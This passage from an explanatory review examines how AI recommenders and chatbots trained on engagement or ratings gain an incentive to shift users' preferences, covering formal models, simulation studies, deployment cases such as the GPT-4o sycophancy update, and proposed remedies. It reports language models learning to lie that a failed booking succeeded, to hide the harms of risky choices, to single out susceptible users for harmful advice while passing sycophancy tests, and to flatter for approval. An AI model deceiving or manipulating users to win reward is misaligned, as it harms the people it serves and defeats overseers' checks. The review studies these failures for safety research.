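The researchers would then swap partners. Pairing an experienced person with a fresh copy of the agent would show how much the person had learned about agents of that type. Pairing the adapted agent with a newcomer would show whether it had become better with people in general or only with its original partner. Besides the score, the study should record who did which jobs and how often the players got in each other's way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 people.

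For customer service, researchers could give people real phones with preset faults and have them call the same agent several times over a few weeks. The agent would guide the person on some calls and control the phone itself on others, with the same information about the problem in both cases. Researchers could then compare success rates to see how much worse the agent does when it works through a real person, and whether that gap shrinks in later calls as the two get used to each other.

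## Do systems that treat people as environment learn to influence them?

Using a recommender or a chatbot every day may change a person's tastes and beliefs. If the designer models that person as part of the environment, this change is a state transition like any other. If the system's reward depends on clicks or ratings, it may get more reward by changing people than by serving them as they are.

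### When changing the person pays

Suppose a video app makes two recommendations to a user. If both match her current tastes, the app earns 0.5 for each. It could instead start with a video that interests her less but gives her a taste for a genre the app has plenty of.

| | First video | Second video | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve her present tastes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shift her tastes first | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

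A system that maximizes the total will shift her tastes. If it discounts the second reward by a factor γ, it will still shift them whenever γ is above 0.25. The algorithm needs no concept of taste to do this. With γ = 0.9, a Q-learner that explores enough will learn a value of 1.21 for the first-step option that shifts her tastes and 0.95 for the one that doesn't.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize this as a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set Θ of "cognitive states", which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the probability of the next cognitive state θ′ as well as the next state s′. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning typically add up engagement as it occurs,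 which amounts to maximizing

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here the person evaluates each step with the preferences she has at that step, so changing those preferences costs the system nothing in itself.

A system may still fail to act on this incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if the behavior would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would learn the behavior given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". For example, a recommender that learns only from the immediate response to each video never credits the first video with the 0.9 that follows.

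### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training keeps such incentives hidden. Their agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 and lowered its next one by 1. The agent was trained to maximize only its current reward (γ = 0), so the researchers expected it to defect, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did.

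But agents often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, because those that had been cooperating earned higher rewards and so survived selection. Even without selection, a Q-learner with a discount factor (γ) of zero kept cooperating in three of five runs. An agent that rarely changes its action mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its effect on the future.

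They found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The simulation was built to produce these shifts, so the experiment shows only that changing the training method can enlarge them.

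In another simulation, users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared two recommenders, one that maximized long-term engagement and one that was myopic. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic one 5.71. But when the same choices were judged by the users' original preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The myopic recommender also changed users' preferences, but less. The researchers had deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave the long-term recommender a reason to push users toward those preferences. They note that not every real setting will have this property.

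In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

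In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it is the closest match to the two-video example because the model gains by changing what the user does before the later rating. In their therapy and politics settings, the model only had to tell users what they wanted to hear.

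The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave harmful advice only to them. If such advice earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, giving it to everyone earns −0.96 on average, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% earns +1 each time. So the rarity of such users doesn't prevent harmful advice if the model can identify them. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, this model scored no worse than it had before training.

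### Evidence from real users

The best-known case in deployment is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

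OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the user data. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

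A controlled experiment at Meta isolates that contribution better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart emoji. They then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
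| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. This is good evidence that training on approval teaches a model to win approval and makes it somewhat less helpful. But only about one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether users' views or tastes had changed.

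In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. Training a system on such ratings would therefore reward the kind of answer that made people less willing to repair their conflicts.

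In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users frequently asked for the validation they got, so the ratings may partly reflect who was asking. The study is observational and doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behavior.

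*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a short-video recommender that trains directly on users' responses. In a live test, this raised watch time by 0.61% and video views by 0.65%. The report argues that real feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways, because it directly reflects users' preferences. Real feedback does reduce the risk that the system will exploit errors in a model that predicts feedback. But watch time would also rise if the system had shifted people's tastes, as in the two-video example.

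These studies show that approval can reward responses that affect people, and that training can make a chatbot seek approval. None of them shows a deployed system learning to change its users because the changed users would give it more reward later.

### Looking less far ahead

If long-term reward creates the incentive to change people, the designer could have the system maximize only the next reward. In the two-video example, it would then choose the video with reward 0.5 over the one with 0.4 and leave the user's tastes unchanged. It also couldn't learn to influence people in ways that take several steps.

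The objection is that some influence is rewarded immediately. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up in the same turn. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Clickbait similarly raises engagement now but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it.

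But looking further ahead also brings back the incentive to change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who hates conspiracy videos until the system shows him one, and then loves them. The system loses 100 points for the first video and earns 100 for each later one, so it comes out ahead from the third video on. They also proved a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could earn without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change optimal. So no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

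### Penalizing the change

A designer can also keep the long horizon and penalize the system for changing people. The penalty in the 2022 recommender study adds two terms to the ordinary engagement objective. One scores the user's choices by her original preferences. The other scores them by what the researchers call her "natural" preferences, which are those she would have developed with a recommender that picked at random.

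| Engagement judged by | Long-term recommender | The same with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty made the system much better by the second and third measures, which isn't surprising because it was trained on them. It also reduced ordinary engagement by 30%, which could discourage companies from using it. More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender with a model of users learned from past choices. A real company would have to rely on such a model because it can't observe preferences directly.

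The harder problem is choosing a baseline for how people's preferences would change without the system's influence. A random recommender is an odd stand-in for natural change, and a penalty for departing from that baseline would also discourage a language app from giving someone a love of Italian novels. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. They don't want systems to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

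One attempt to remove the incentive to change the environment rotated learners among copies of it, so that the benefit of any change a learner made went to the next learner in that copy. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma test but not in the simulated news service.

Filtering the training data is another option. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. Their booking assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

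### Assistance games

The remedies described so far still treat the person as part of the environment. An assistance game makes her a second player and gives the machine her reward to maximize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a two-player Markov game (S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ) between a human H and a robot R. The states S, action sets Aᴴ and Aᴿ, transition function T and discount factor γ are those of any Markov game. The other three components are specific to assistance games. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true parameter, θ, never changes, and only the human observes it. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and both know P₀(s, θ), the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.

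The robot has to infer θ from what the human does, so clicks and ratings are now evidence about the reward instead of the reward itself. In the two-video example, suppose the second video of the new genre is worth only 0.1 by the user's original tastes. Shifting her tastes is then worth 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 1.0 for serving her original tastes, so the robot has no reason to shift them.

Making the person a player also gives her a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with every θ equally likely would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but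 a robot that interprets this as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

This works only if the robot interprets the hint correctly, and a wrong model of the person can do more harm than a missed hint. Suppose someone prefers news to gossip but clicks on gossip 60% of the time out of habit. The robot assumes that people click on what they prefer 70% of the time. After ten clicks, six of them on gossip, it calculates odds of about 5 to 1 that she prefers gossip. After a hundred clicks at the same rate, the odds are over 20 million to 1. More data raises the odds it gives to the wrong answer, so it will show her gossip because it mistakes this for serving her interest.

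Large assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer. It moved to a Minecraft-like building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that let a human and an assistant who learn over repeated interactions approach about 63% of the reward of the best joint policy. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a higher share.

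An assistance game protects people through its shared, fixed reward. Modeling people as agents isn't enough by itself, since methods for shaping other learners also model them as agents, and those models are used to exploit them.

### When preferences change

Real people's preferences (θ) change, so the designer has to decide which version of the person the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

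| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | Rewards shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every objection she had before the change |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
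| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays immediately |
| One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | May allow the system to do nothing |

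An assistance game that keeps θ at its first value corresponds to the third answer. It can still lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition should encourage him to become one. But he hates being a poet once he becomes one, and an assistant that still serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him.

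### Help or manipulation?

Defenders of these systems can reply that all useful advice influences people. A tutor who leaves a student's beliefs unchanged has failed, and people go to therapists to change. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, and by that definition a good tutor influences students too. The researchers accept that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a system for education or therapy.

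The formal model can't separate good influence from bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates exercise until he tries it and then loves it. Many people would want the system to get him started. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that a different story about the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

How a system changes a person, and whether the person would endorse the change, also matters more than whether the designer treats the person as part of the environment. A tutoring program can treat students as part of the environment and still do them good if its reward is a fair test of what they have learned. Sharma and colleagues look at whether an interaction leaves someone with false beliefs, with judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or with actions that conflict with their values. They don't count changed behavior or deference as harmful in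 itself. By this standard, the booking assistant's lie is clearly wrong, while a chatbot that drafts a difficult message at a user's request is much harder to judge.

### Measuring the effect in real users

To find out how common the effect is, researchers would need to measure changes in people separately from improvements in the system. They could randomly assign users to three versions of a recommender or chatbot for several months. The first would stay fixed, the second would keep training on immediate feedback, and the third would train on feedback over several weeks. All the users would then rate the same set of videos or answers. If ratings in the third group had moved towards what its version tends to serve, and those in the first group had not, the system would have changed its users' tastes.

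The researchers would also test each version on new users. A system that had gained by changing its own users should do better with them than with newcomers, while one that had simply improved should do equally well with both.

A model's overall success rate depends on both how well it does each task and which tasks users give it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two email-writing models. The new model does at least as well as the old one on both routine and difficult requests. But its excellent first drafts encourage users to try harder tasks next, so its overall success rate is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the old model. A company that chose by overall success rate would keep the worse model, and a system trained on that rate could raise its score by keeping people on easy requests. Li recommends reporting the overall score along with what users asked for and how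 well the model did on each type of task.

The study would have to be large. If a system shifted 2% of its users by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average would move by only 0.2 points, so researchers would need to look for small groups with large changes. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, they would need about 130,000 conversations to expect 100 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Longer conversations might not replace more users. Li shows in a simple model that estimates become less precise as the conversation goes on if users and the system react strongly enough to each other.

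Finally, the researchers would show participants how their tastes or opinions had changed and what the system had served them, and ask whether they were glad of the change. Independent reviewers would check whether the system had misled participants, since people who have come to believe something false may be happy with the change.
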